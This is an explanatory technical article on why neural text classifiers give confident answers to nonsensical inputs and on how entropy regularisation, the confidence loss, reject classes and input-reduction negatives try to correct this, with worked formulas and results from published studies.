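# Entropy regularisation against nonsensical inputs, and the problem of constructing negative examples in NLP

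## Why do text classifiers give confident answers to nonsense?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of labels, for instance "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It returns a label for any string of words, including strings that mean nothing to a person, and it often attaches a high probability to the result. Entropy regularisation is one proposed remedy. Developers generate meaningless inputs, add them to the training data as "negative examples", and reward the model for being uncertain about them. (A negative example in this sense has nothing to do with a "negative" class such as negative sentiment.)

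Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, gave a reading comprehension model a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and asked what Tesla spent his investor Astor's money on. The model chose the correct phrase, "Colorado Springs experiments", with a probability of 0.78. When the researchers cut the question to the single word "did", the model chose the same phrase with a probability of 0.91.

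No reader could tell what the one-word question means, so it is a nonsensical input, one for which a competent reader would find no label justified. The labels in this task are the positions in the paragraph where an answer may start and end, and the model chooses among them the same way a sentiment classifier chooses between positive and negative.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number for each label, a score that can take any value. The softmax function then turns the K scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

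p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. In natural language inference, a common test task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for these labels become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 become the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores affect the result. So even if a network gave all three labels very low scores on a garbled sentence, softmax would erase that signal. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the output can indicate doubt only if the scores are nearly equal.

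The confidence of a prediction is the probability of the top label. Entropy measures how spread out the whole set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

With three labels and natural logarithms, entropy reaches its maximum of about 1.10 when each label has probability 1/3. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) treats confidence and entropy as the two common measures of a classifier's uncertainty. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but not always. The probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 both give a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

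### Calibration

Whether a confidence of 0.91 is too high depends on how often the model is right when it gives that figure. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 51 of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 26 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

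Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 8.0% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and 6.6% for one that sorted film reviews as positive or negative, but under 1% for a classifier of Reuters news. These figures may be somewhat low, since *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which binning made ECE understate the true error.

ECE also leaves out nonsensical inputs, because it compares predictions with correct labels and a nonsensical input has none. A classifier could have an ECE of zero on film reviews and still give 99% confidence to a random string of words.

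Nonsense also differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which comes from a different source than the training data. A restaurant review is OOD for a classifier trained on film reviews, yet it makes sense and has a correct label. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) use "OOD" for inputs unrelated to the task. They separate "far" cases, such as noise, from "close" ones that resemble the training data. They suspect that the close cases are harder, and give the example of a diagnostic system that confidently classifies a new disease as a known one.

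### Rubbish images and adversarial examples

The problem first drew wide attention in image recognition. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images by repeatedly altering them at random and keeping the ones to which a trained network gave a higher probability for some category. On a network that read handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced patterns that looked nothing like digits but received at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool with pixel noise, and median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds. When the images instead came from a generator that favours symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contained a recognisable feature of their category, such as the red stitching on a white background in the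 "baseball" image.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found that classifiers can give confident answers to random noise, without any search for inputs that fool them. They fed 10,000 images of pure noise to digit classifiers and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. One network made an error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. They called such inputs "rubbish class" examples, and wrote that a classifier with no label for rubbish should ideally give a nearly uniform, high-entropy output on them. Entropy regularisation trains the classifier to produce this kind of output.

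In the same experiment, replacing the softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, which can all be low at once, reduced the error rate to 68%, with an average confidence of 87.9%. The forced choice among labels therefore seems to account for some of the errors, but most remained without it.

A rubbish example is in a sense the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which a small change that should not alter a model's answer does alter it. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel of a digit by a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digit readable, and one network then misread 89.4% of the images. In a rubbish example, the change is large and should destroy the answer, yet the model still gives the same one, as with the word "did". A model needs to be less sensitive to swapping "film" for "movie" and more sensitive to losing the whole question, so training against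 one fault does not necessarily help with the other.

Goodfellow and colleagues traced both adversarial examples and confident answers to nonsense to one cause, that networks behave too much like linear functions, whose outputs grow more extreme as the input moves away from the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation of adversarial examples, finding that networks are unusually non-linear along the directions that produce them.

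### Proposed causes

The simplest explanation is that standard training uses only inputs that have a label. The loss, −log p(correct label), falls as the model puts more probability on that label, and nothing penalises confidence on other kinds of input. Yet a text model accepts any sequence of strings, as Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) point out in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*. When they sorted the words of a hypothesis alphabetically, an inference model still answered "entailment" with a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the original sentence. Nguyen and colleagues note that a classifier divides the entire space of possible inputs among its labels, and the region it gives to a label can be far larger than the area the training examples occupy. This explains why the model is free to be confident on nonsense, but not why its probabilities come out high rather than middling.

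One reason, according to Guo and colleagues, is that networks overfit the loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence in answers that are already right. In one of their image experiments, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test data rose, because the network's probabilities became less reliable even as it classified more images correctly. Deeper and wider networks had higher calibration error, as did networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

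*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a result by Bai and colleagues that certain classifiers are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models such as ConvNeXt are instead underconfident on the kind of images they learned from. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant, reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016. But on the most severely corrupted images, it raised the ECE of EVA, another new model, by 0.034. Good calibration on ordinary input is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on strange input.

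*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a third, mathematical explanation. It applies to networks built from the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where each label's score has the form α(v_k · x) + a_k. Unless two labels share the same weights v_k, the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to α in almost every direction, so the softmax pushes the confidence towards 1. Dividing the scores by a constant does not prevent this, since the gap still grows without limit. Networks of radial basis functions, whose units respond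 only near stored points, give nearly uniform probabilities far from the data, but Goodfellow and colleagues had little success in training deep versions of them.

This theorem does not apply directly to text, because it needs inputs that can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues note that it does not apply directly even to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. A text model looks up each word in a finite table of vectors, so a user cannot multiply a word's vector by a thousand. The transformer networks that now dominate language processing also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the internal signals. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for idealised networks of infinite width, one such step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. Bounded scores can still produce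 confident answers, since with two labels a gap of 5 between the scores gives a confidence above 99%.

However, some evidence suggests that networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets, including product reviews processed by a small transformer. The more the test data differed from the training data, the closer the predictions moved to a constant, roughly the overall frequencies of the labels, which is usually a high-entropy output. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed internal constants dominated the result. This pattern would make classifiers uncertain about nonsense if it held for every kind of input, but the paper found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Its text data also consisted of real reviews, so the experiment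 does not show what happens with word salad.

Word salad most likely escapes this pattern because it is fairly close to the training data. A shuffled sentence contains the same words as before, and those words may be most of what the model relies on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this sort of failure shortcut learning and argue that it underlies many of the problems of deep learning. Shortcuts are easy to find in natural language inference data. Crowd workers who had to write a contradicting sentence often just added a "not", and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier can do well on the task without seeing the premise. A similar pattern appears in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which lists "not", "nobody",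 "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that reads only the hypothesis, with an average confidence of 0.84. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of shortcuts in data written by language models.

Shortcuts make it harder to say what the model has done wrong. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes image classifiers that stay confident with 95% of the picture masked. The remaining pixels look like nonsense to people, but they are valid statistical evidence within the benchmark and are enough for high test accuracy. The word "nobody" on its own may likewise predict "contradiction" quite well in a particular dataset. Calling such an input nonsensical means judging evidence by whether it makes sense to a human reader, rather than by whether it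 predicts the label in the dataset.

### Why it matters

A classifier that never signals doubt gives no warning when it is wrong, and on a large scale the damage can be considerable. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise up to 1,629 languages, with an average score above 90% on clean test data. They then used such models to collect text from the web. For many smaller languages, human judges found that only around 5% of the collected text was in the right language. The supposed corpus of Aymara, a language of the Andes, consisted mostly of text with broken character encoding, and the one for Ilocano, from the Philippines, contained vast amounts of garbled program code. Base rates explain some of this, because even a tiny share of misclassified pages outnumbers the genuine pages in a language that has very few. But the models also had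 no label for garbage, so they labelled it as one language or another, and each small language collected a different type.

Large language models still have this problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that models used as graders sometimes passed answers consisting only of punctuation.

A commercial model that answers nonsense is also exposed to theft, because an outsider can send it queries, collect the answers and train a copy on them. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) showed that the queries need not be meaningful. Copies trained on answers to largely random word strings reached 90.1% accuracy on film-review sentiment, against 93.1% for the original, and 76.3% against 85.8% on inference. The answers were partly arbitrary, since five reading-comprehension models that differed only in their random starting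 point agreed far less on random questions than on real ones, but they still carried enough of what the original had learned to train a useful copy. Lower confidence alone would probably be a weak defence. When the queries were drawn from encyclopedia text, copies trained only on the top labels were nearly as accurate as those trained on the probabilities.

### Four meanings of "robustness"

Papers on this subject often claim to make a model more robust, which can mean at least four different things. The table shows what each would mean for a film review classifier.

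| Meaning | Example input | What a robust model does |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting invalid input | A review with its words in alphabetical order | Gives no label, or spreads its probabilities evenly |
| Detecting OOD input | A weather report in good English | Flags the text as foreign to the task |
| Accuracy on data from new sources | A restaurant review | Labels the sentiment correctly |
| Resistance to adversarial changes | A film review in which an attacker has swapped one word for a synonym | Keeps the correct label |

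Researchers usually score detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random valid input above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 50%. They measure the other two properties by accuracy on new or altered data. Some of these aims can conflict. A restaurant review is OOD for this classifier, so a strict detector would reject it, even though a classifier robust in the third sense should label it.

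Early experiments showed that a network could learn to handle some nonsensical inputs and still be fooled by others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, without reducing its accuracy on clean digits. It still failed on noise that they had adjusted towards a particular digit, and its error rate on ordinary test images did not fall significantly. Nguyen and colleagues added their evolved images to the training data under an extra label for fooling images. In the photograph network, this reduced the median confidence that new evolved images could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. It did not help the digit network. After 15 rounds of retraining, with fooling images making up a quarter of the training set, evolution still produced new ones that the network classified with near-certainty.

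## What does penalising confidence on nonsense do to a classifier?

Entropy regularisation adds a term for negative examples to the standard training loss, which covers only labelled inputs:

loss = (average of −log p(y|x) over real examples) − λ × (average of H(p(·|x̃)) over negative examples)

Here x is a real input with the correct label y, x̃ is a negative example, and λ is a positive number chosen by the developer. Training minimises the loss, so the minus sign pushes the model towards high entropy on negative examples. Suppose λ is 1 and the model gives the correct label of a real example a probability of 0.9, which adds 0.11 to the loss. If its probabilities on a negative example are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their entropy is 0.11, and subtracting it leaves a loss of about zero. Equal probabilities would lower the loss to −0.99. Nobody has to annotate the negative examples, because the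 target is the same for all of them.

Feng and colleagues applied this loss to text by fine-tuning, or further training, a model that could already do the task. They summed over examples instead of averaging, and their method can produce several negatives from one real example, so the effective weight of the negatives was λ times the number of negatives per real example. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a trained model, for three more passes through the data. Their printed formula has a plus sign before the entropy, which would reward confidence on nonsense if λ is positive, but their description and results fit a minus sign.

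### Two distances from equal probabilities

A close relative, the confidence loss, comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. It treats each negative example as if its correct answer were a probability of 1/K for every one of the K labels, and applies ordinary cross-entropy to that target:

−(1/K) × (log p₁ + … + log p_K)

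Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, use the same expression and call it the "Entropic Open-Set loss". They prove that it is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, and note that it resembles entropy but is not identical to it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes the relation exact. For two sets of probabilities a and b, KL(a‖b) is the sum of a_k log(a_k/b_k) over all labels. It is zero when a and b are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping a and b generally changes its value. If p is the model's output and u gives every label 1/K, then

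KL(p‖u) = log K − H(p)

KL(u‖p) = −(1/K) × (log p₁ + … + log p_K) − log K

Since log K is a constant, maximising entropy is the same as minimising KL(p‖u), whereas the confidence loss minimises KL(u‖p). Both are smallest when all labels have equal probability, but they penalise other outputs differently. KL(p‖u) weights each label by the model's own probability, so a label with a probability near zero adds little to the penalty. KL(u‖p) weights all labels equally, so such a label can add a great deal. For the output (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005), KL(p‖u) is 1.09, close to its maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10, while KL(u‖p) is 3.97 and has no upper limit. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, prove that KL(u‖p) is infinite if any label has a probability of zero. The penalty for an output of (0.5, 0.5, 0) on a negative example would therefore be only 0.41 under the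 entropy term but infinite under the confidence loss.

### How strongly each loss pushes

Training adjusts the scores z₁, …, z_K according to the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each score. For the confidence loss the calculation is short. Each log p_j equals z_j − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), and the derivative of the second part with respect to z_i is p_i. Averaging over the K labels gives

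gradient of the confidence loss = p_i − 1/K

For entropy, the softmax rule is that p_i changes with its own score at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and every other p_j changes with z_i at the rate −p_j p_i. Inserting these rates into H = −Σ p_j log p_j and collecting terms gives the formula that appears in Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*:

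gradient of H = p_i × (−log p_i − H)

A saturated prediction is one that is already almost certain, such as (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005). Its entropy is 0.0086 and −log 0.999 is 0.0010, so the entropy term pushes the top score down with a strength of 0.999 × (0.0086 − 0.0010) ≈ 0.008. The confidence loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.999 − 0.333 ≈ 0.67, about 88 times as much. The table gives the same comparison for other three-label predictions, where the two lower labels share the remaining probability equally.

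| Top probability | Push from the entropy term | Push from the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.67 |

The two losses are nearly interchangeable when the predicted probabilities are close to equal, but the entropy term weakens at high confidence. When the other labels have equal scores, the entropy term's gradient with respect to the top score has magnitude p(1 − p)g, where p is the top probability and g is the gap between the top score and the others. As g grows, 1 − p shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the increase in g.

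This matters because the method usually starts from a trained model, which tends to be saturated on the inputs that need correcting. The RoBERTa models of Gupta and colleagues had an average confidence between 92% and 99% on meaningless inputs, depending on the dataset. Under the entropy term, the most overconfident predictions are the slowest to change. A larger λ helps, but no single value makes the two losses equivalent. A λ of 88 would match the confidence loss at a top probability of 0.999 but make the entropy term almost 90 times too strong at 0.6.

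The entropy term's weak push may still be enough. The push from ordinary cross-entropy also fades as the model learns an example, and its strength is only 0.001 when the correct label of a real example has a probability of 0.999. The entropy term's push is about eight times as strong, so it can gradually lower the model's confidence on nonsense once the model fits its real examples well. It will have trouble only where the model still gets many real examples wrong, since each of those can push with a strength close to 1.

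Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, observed the fading directly, although on real examples. They trained models to check claims about COVID-19 against evidence, adding either a reward for entropy or a penalty for the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the model's predictions. As the models became more confident, the entropy fell towards zero, while the cross-entropy penalty kept growing.

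### A separate label for nonsense

Developers can instead add a reject class, an extra label K + 1 meaning "invalid", and train the classifier to assign negative examples to it using ordinary cross-entropy. On a saturated prediction, this loss pushes down the top class's score with a strength equal to that class's probability, here 0.999, so the push does not fade either.

The main difference is that a reject class separates invalid inputs from valid inputs whose label is unclear, whereas the confidence loss and the entropy term give both a flat set of probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins from photographs. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a good classifier gives every country an equal probability for a photograph of that side. If poker chips serve as negative examples, the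 confidence loss trains the model to give them equal probabilities too, so its output no longer distinguishes the two kinds of picture. A reject class separates them easily. In text, the review "I saw this film on Tuesday" is valid but contains no sentiment, and a film review classifier trained with the confidence loss would ideally give it the same flat probabilities as word salad.

Dhamija and colleagues favour equal-probability targets over a reject class. They argue that a reject class forces all unknown inputs, however varied, into one region of the network's internal representation, whereas equal probabilities allow an unknown input to share features with known classes. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with letters as negatives, and tested it on characters of the Devanagari script. At a threshold that let one in a thousand of those characters pass as a digit, the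 network with equal-probability targets still classified 87% of real digits correctly, against 44% with a reject class. The advantage did not hold for a larger network that classified colour photographs, with house numbers as the unknown inputs. The corresponding figures were 23% with equal-probability targets, 30% with a reject class and 29% without any negatives in training.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference between the confidence loss and a reject class in their broader image experiments. They measured the share of foreign images that a model accepted at a threshold that kept 95% of valid ones. Averaged over five settings, this share was 61% for ordinary classifiers, 19.5% with the confidence loss, and between 19.3% and 19.6% with a reject class, depending on how they computed the score. Gupta and colleagues found that a reject class detected scrambled sentences better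 than the entropy term did.

### Similar methods with other aims

Entropy regularisation and the confidence loss apply two older penalties to negative examples. Entropy regularisation rewards entropy, as the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues does on real training examples. The confidence loss adds a cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, as label smoothing does on those real examples.

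| Quantity minimised | On real examples | On negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖u) | Confidence penalty | Entropy regularisation |
| KL(u‖p) | Label smoothing | Confidence loss |

On real examples, the confidence penalty is meant to prevent overfitting. Pereyra and colleagues argue that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong labels are part of what it has learned. Given a picture of a BMW, for example, it should assign "Audi" a higher probability than "carrot". Training that pushes the probability of every wrong label towards zero destroys this information. Their penalty reduced the error on handwritten digits from 1.28% to 1.17%, and on small colour photographs from 7.04% to 6.77%. They also tried applying the penalty only when the entropy fell below a threshold, which sped up training but added another setting to tune.

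Label smoothing changes the target. With three labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.933 for the correct label and 0.033 for each of the others, so the ideal confidence on a clear-cut real example is 0.933. With an entropy reward of similar weight, the ideal confidence would stay above 0.999, because KL(p‖u) increases very little as confidence approaches 1. Meister and colleagues nevertheless found that, once they had tuned the strength of each penalty, the two methods gave almost the same translation quality on a large German–English dataset (scores of 31.7 and 31.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations). Tuning seems to compensate for much of the difference between the two penalties, at least on real examples.

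Neither technique gives the model any information about nonsense. Gupta and colleagues tested label smoothing on an inference task, where it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06. But when they reordered the words of the hypotheses, the model trained with label smoothing kept its original answer in 81.9% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the model trained without it.

Temperature scaling is more limited still, because it only rescales the scores after training. It never changes which label scores highest. With two labels, it also cannot change how inputs rank by confidence, so a meaningless string that ranked above a genuine review stays above it.

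Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data and gives each one the label of the original. If x′ is a review with one word swapped for a synonym, the loss is −log p(y|x′), and the model learns to ignore the change. A negative example instead teaches the model that the altered input no longer supports the label. For intermediate changes, such as deleting three words, someone has to decide whether the input keeps its label or becomes a negative example.

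### The ideal result of the confidence loss

How uncertain should a model trained in this way become? Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the exact answer for the confidence loss, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Let p(y|x,i) be the true probability of label y when x is a real input. Let p(i|x) be the chance that x is a real input and not a negative. The best possible output is then

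p*(y|x) = p(i|x) × p(y|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x)) / K

The proof considers one input x at a time. Suppose x occurs with frequency p(x|i) among real inputs and p(x|o) among negatives. Its contribution to the expected loss is

−p(x|i) × Σ p(y|x,i) log q_y − λ × p(x|o) × Σ (1/K) log q_y

where q_y is the model's output for label y and the sums run over all labels. Dividing by p(x|i) + λp(x|o) does not affect which q is best. It turns the two weights into p(i|x) and 1 − p(i|x), with

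p(i|x) = p(x|i) / (p(x|i) + λ × p(x|o))

Both terms contain log q_y, so they merge into a single cross-entropy whose target is p(i|x) × p(y|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K. A cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, which gives the formula.

With three labels and an input whose most likely label has a true probability of 0.9, the ideal confidence is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.89 when p(i|x) is 0.99. It falls to 0.62 when p(i|x) is 0.5 and to 0.34, barely above one third, when p(i|x) is 0.01. The theorem does not cover the entropy term, whose optimum has no such simple form. If the other two labels have true probabilities of 0.05 each, solving numerically for that optimum gives 0.90, 0.62 and 0.34 for the same three values of p(i|x). In this example the two losses have nearly the same optimum and differ mainly in how fast training reaches it.

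Under the formula, λ matters in the ideal case only for inputs that occur among both the negatives and the real examples, where it acts as the ratio of negatives to real inputs. Inputs that occur only among the negatives get equal class probabilities for any positive λ. If x is equally frequent in both sets, the confidence is 0.62 when λ is 1, as above, 0.52 when λ is 2, and 0.85 when λ is 0.1.

In practice λ has a wider effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier for 100 categories of photographs, using a varied collection of web images as negatives. With λ at 0.1, it accepted 17.9% of new images from that collection. With λ at 1, it accepted 1.3%, and its accuracy stayed at about 77%. Those images probably overlap little with the real data, so λ seems to influence how thoroughly the network learns to distinguish the two, as well as where it sets the boundary between them. For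 a classifier with ten categories, detection of images from unfamiliar sources varied little over the same range of λ.

### Negatives that overlap with real inputs

If negative examples resemble real inputs too closely, p(i|x) falls for real inputs as well, leaving the model underconfident. Suppose a developer creates negatives by deleting most words from film reviews. "A truly wonderful film" might become "wonderful", which some people would write as a complete review. If 95% of the real reviews that consist of "wonderful" are positive, and the string is equally common among real and negative examples, the ideal confidence with two labels and a λ of 1 drops from 0.95 to about 0.73.

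Exact duplicates are rare, but partial resemblance may have a similar effect because a network generalises from shared features. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi tested how much information such negatives contain. They shortened claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, by deleting the words least important to a model, then trained a new model on the fragments with the correct labels. The new model's accuracy was 94.1% on other fragments, against 96.2% for a model that used full claims and 79.4% for one that used random words of the same length. The fragments are therefore close to ordinary labelled data for a classifier.

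The evidence that such overlap harms confidence on real inputs is weaker. On the COVID-19 claims, calibration error was 15.2% with no penalty, 13.5% with an entropy reward on the fragments, and 7.3% with the same reward on real examples. The fragments provided only a small part of the benefit, but they did not make calibration worse.

### Negatives that lie far from real inputs

The opposite mistake is to choose negatives that are too easy. For an input that occurs in neither set, p(i|x) is undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. The model's output there depends on how it generalises.

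Lee and colleagues show this with two clusters of points on a plane, one for each class. They scattered 100 negative points over a square 100 units wide and trained a small network with the confidence loss. The network remained overconfident in areas around the clusters that contained no negatives. When they instead put 100 negatives in a square 40 units wide, closer to the clusters, the network was confident only at the clusters and uncertain across the rest of the larger square, including the area beyond the negatives.

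Image experiments show the same asymmetry. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters as negatives also protected it against colour photographs, but training with photographs did not protect it against letters. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier of colour photographs with house numbers as negatives. At a threshold that kept 95% of valid images, it rejected 99.8% of house numbers, up from 13.7% without negatives, but only 9.9% of images from an unfamiliar photograph collection, down from 13.6%. They therefore built a generator that produces negatives at the edge of the real data.

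Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the house-number experiment with a different network. It accepted almost none of the house numbers but 64% of images from seven other sources, which was hardly better than training without negatives. They also warn that a trivial difference, such as a slightly different resizing method, can make good negatives useless. The network can learn to separate the training sets perfectly by detecting the resizing, and gain no ability to recognise anything else.

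Strings of random characters are far from real film reviews, so a review classifier trained with them as negative examples could stay confident about inputs closer to real reviews, such as shuffled sentences, half-finished reviews and machine-translated gibberish. A developer therefore has to find negative examples that resemble real text but lack its evidence for a label, and the formula doesn't show how to find them.

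### From the ideal classifier to a real one

Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that their result is asymptotic, meaning that it assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and a network's design may bias training towards some solutions. The gap between theory and practice is especially wide for text, because most sentences longer than a few words occur once or never. A model therefore cannot estimate p(i|x) by counting and has to infer it from similar sentences, but the formula does not specify which sentences count as similar.

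Penalising confidence on nonsense does not change an ideal model's accuracy on real inputs. Adding the same amount to every label leaves their order unchanged, so the top label stays the same however much the model's confidence falls. The entropy term also preserves the order. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless saw accuracy on valid text fall by more than one percentage point in some cases after entropy regularisation. Such a loss must come from limited data, limited capacity or incomplete training.

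Finite networks can also do better than the formula suggests. In one experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a photograph classifier with only the ordinary loss, but had it share its internal layers with a separate output that learned to tell real images from negatives. The negatives do not change the ideal solution for such a classifier. With ten categories, however, the share of foreign images it accepted fell from 53% to 29%. With 100 categories, the share stayed at about 67%. The theory does not explain why the classifier improved in the first case but not in the second.

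## What happens when the nonsense is made by deleting words the model ignores?

Feng and colleagues made their negative examples with a procedure called input reduction. It starts from a real input and repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the classifier, stopping when the next deletion would change the prediction. In their experiments, the remaining words were usually nonsense. If the model had relied on the same words as a human reader, they would have been a short statement of the evidence.

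### How input reduction works

The importance of a word is the confidence that the model loses without it:

importance of word i = p(y|x) − p(y|x without word i)

Here y is the label the model predicts for the full input x. The deletion procedure doesn't use the correct label, so a model's accuracy on the fragments always equals its accuracy on the originals.

Measuring importance directly takes one extra run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues used a cheaper approximation. A network represents each word as a vector e_i, and deleting the word is roughly like shrinking that vector to zero. If the probability changed at a constant rate along the way, the loss of confidence would be the dot product of the vector and the gradient:

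importance of word i ≈ e_i · ∂p(y|x)/∂e_i

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this figure for every word at once. In their experiments, using it deleted the same words as the exact calculation.

One example comes from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. In the passage, two American football teams prepare for the Super Bowl, the Panthers at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question is about the Broncos. The model gives one probability for the first word of its answer and another for the last.

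| Word deleted | Question that remains | First word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
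| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The model answered "Stanford University" at every step. "Broncos" had the lowest gradient-based importance of any word in the question, but without it a reader could only narrow the answer down to two places. A confidence of about 0.5 would therefore be reasonable once the word was removed, but the model's confidence fell that far only at the last step.

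Deleting a word can abruptly change the importance of the words that remain. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. A list of important words for the full input therefore does not show which words will be left at the end.

To find the shortest possible fragments, Feng and colleagues added beam search, which follows several orders of deletion at once. At each step it may delete any of the five least important words. It considers fewer words as the text gets shorter, and only the least important one once four words remain.

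### Testing the fragments on people

Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to SQuAD, the inference dataset SNLI, and VQA, a dataset of questions about images. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact. The fragments averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on the first two datasets and rose on VQA. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model answered "contradiction" with probability 0.98, and still gave that answer with probability 0.71 when only "dancing" remained.

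The researchers tested whether the fragments still contained enough information for a person, using 200 correctly classified examples from each task. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the fragments. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 80.6 on full questions and 31.7 on fragments. On VQA, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. Workers also compared each fragment with a version of the original cut to the same length by deleting words at random, and chose the better one. On SQuAD they preferred the fragment 53.7% of the time, which is close to chance.

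The SNLI results are less clear. Human accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% when the correct answer was "entailment", but only from 76.2% to 60.6% for "contradiction" and from 55.4% to 52.7% for "neutral". Mean accuracy over the three labels was 47% on fragments, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Some one-word hypotheses therefore still helped people, and training a model to give all three labels equal probability on every fragment would go too far.

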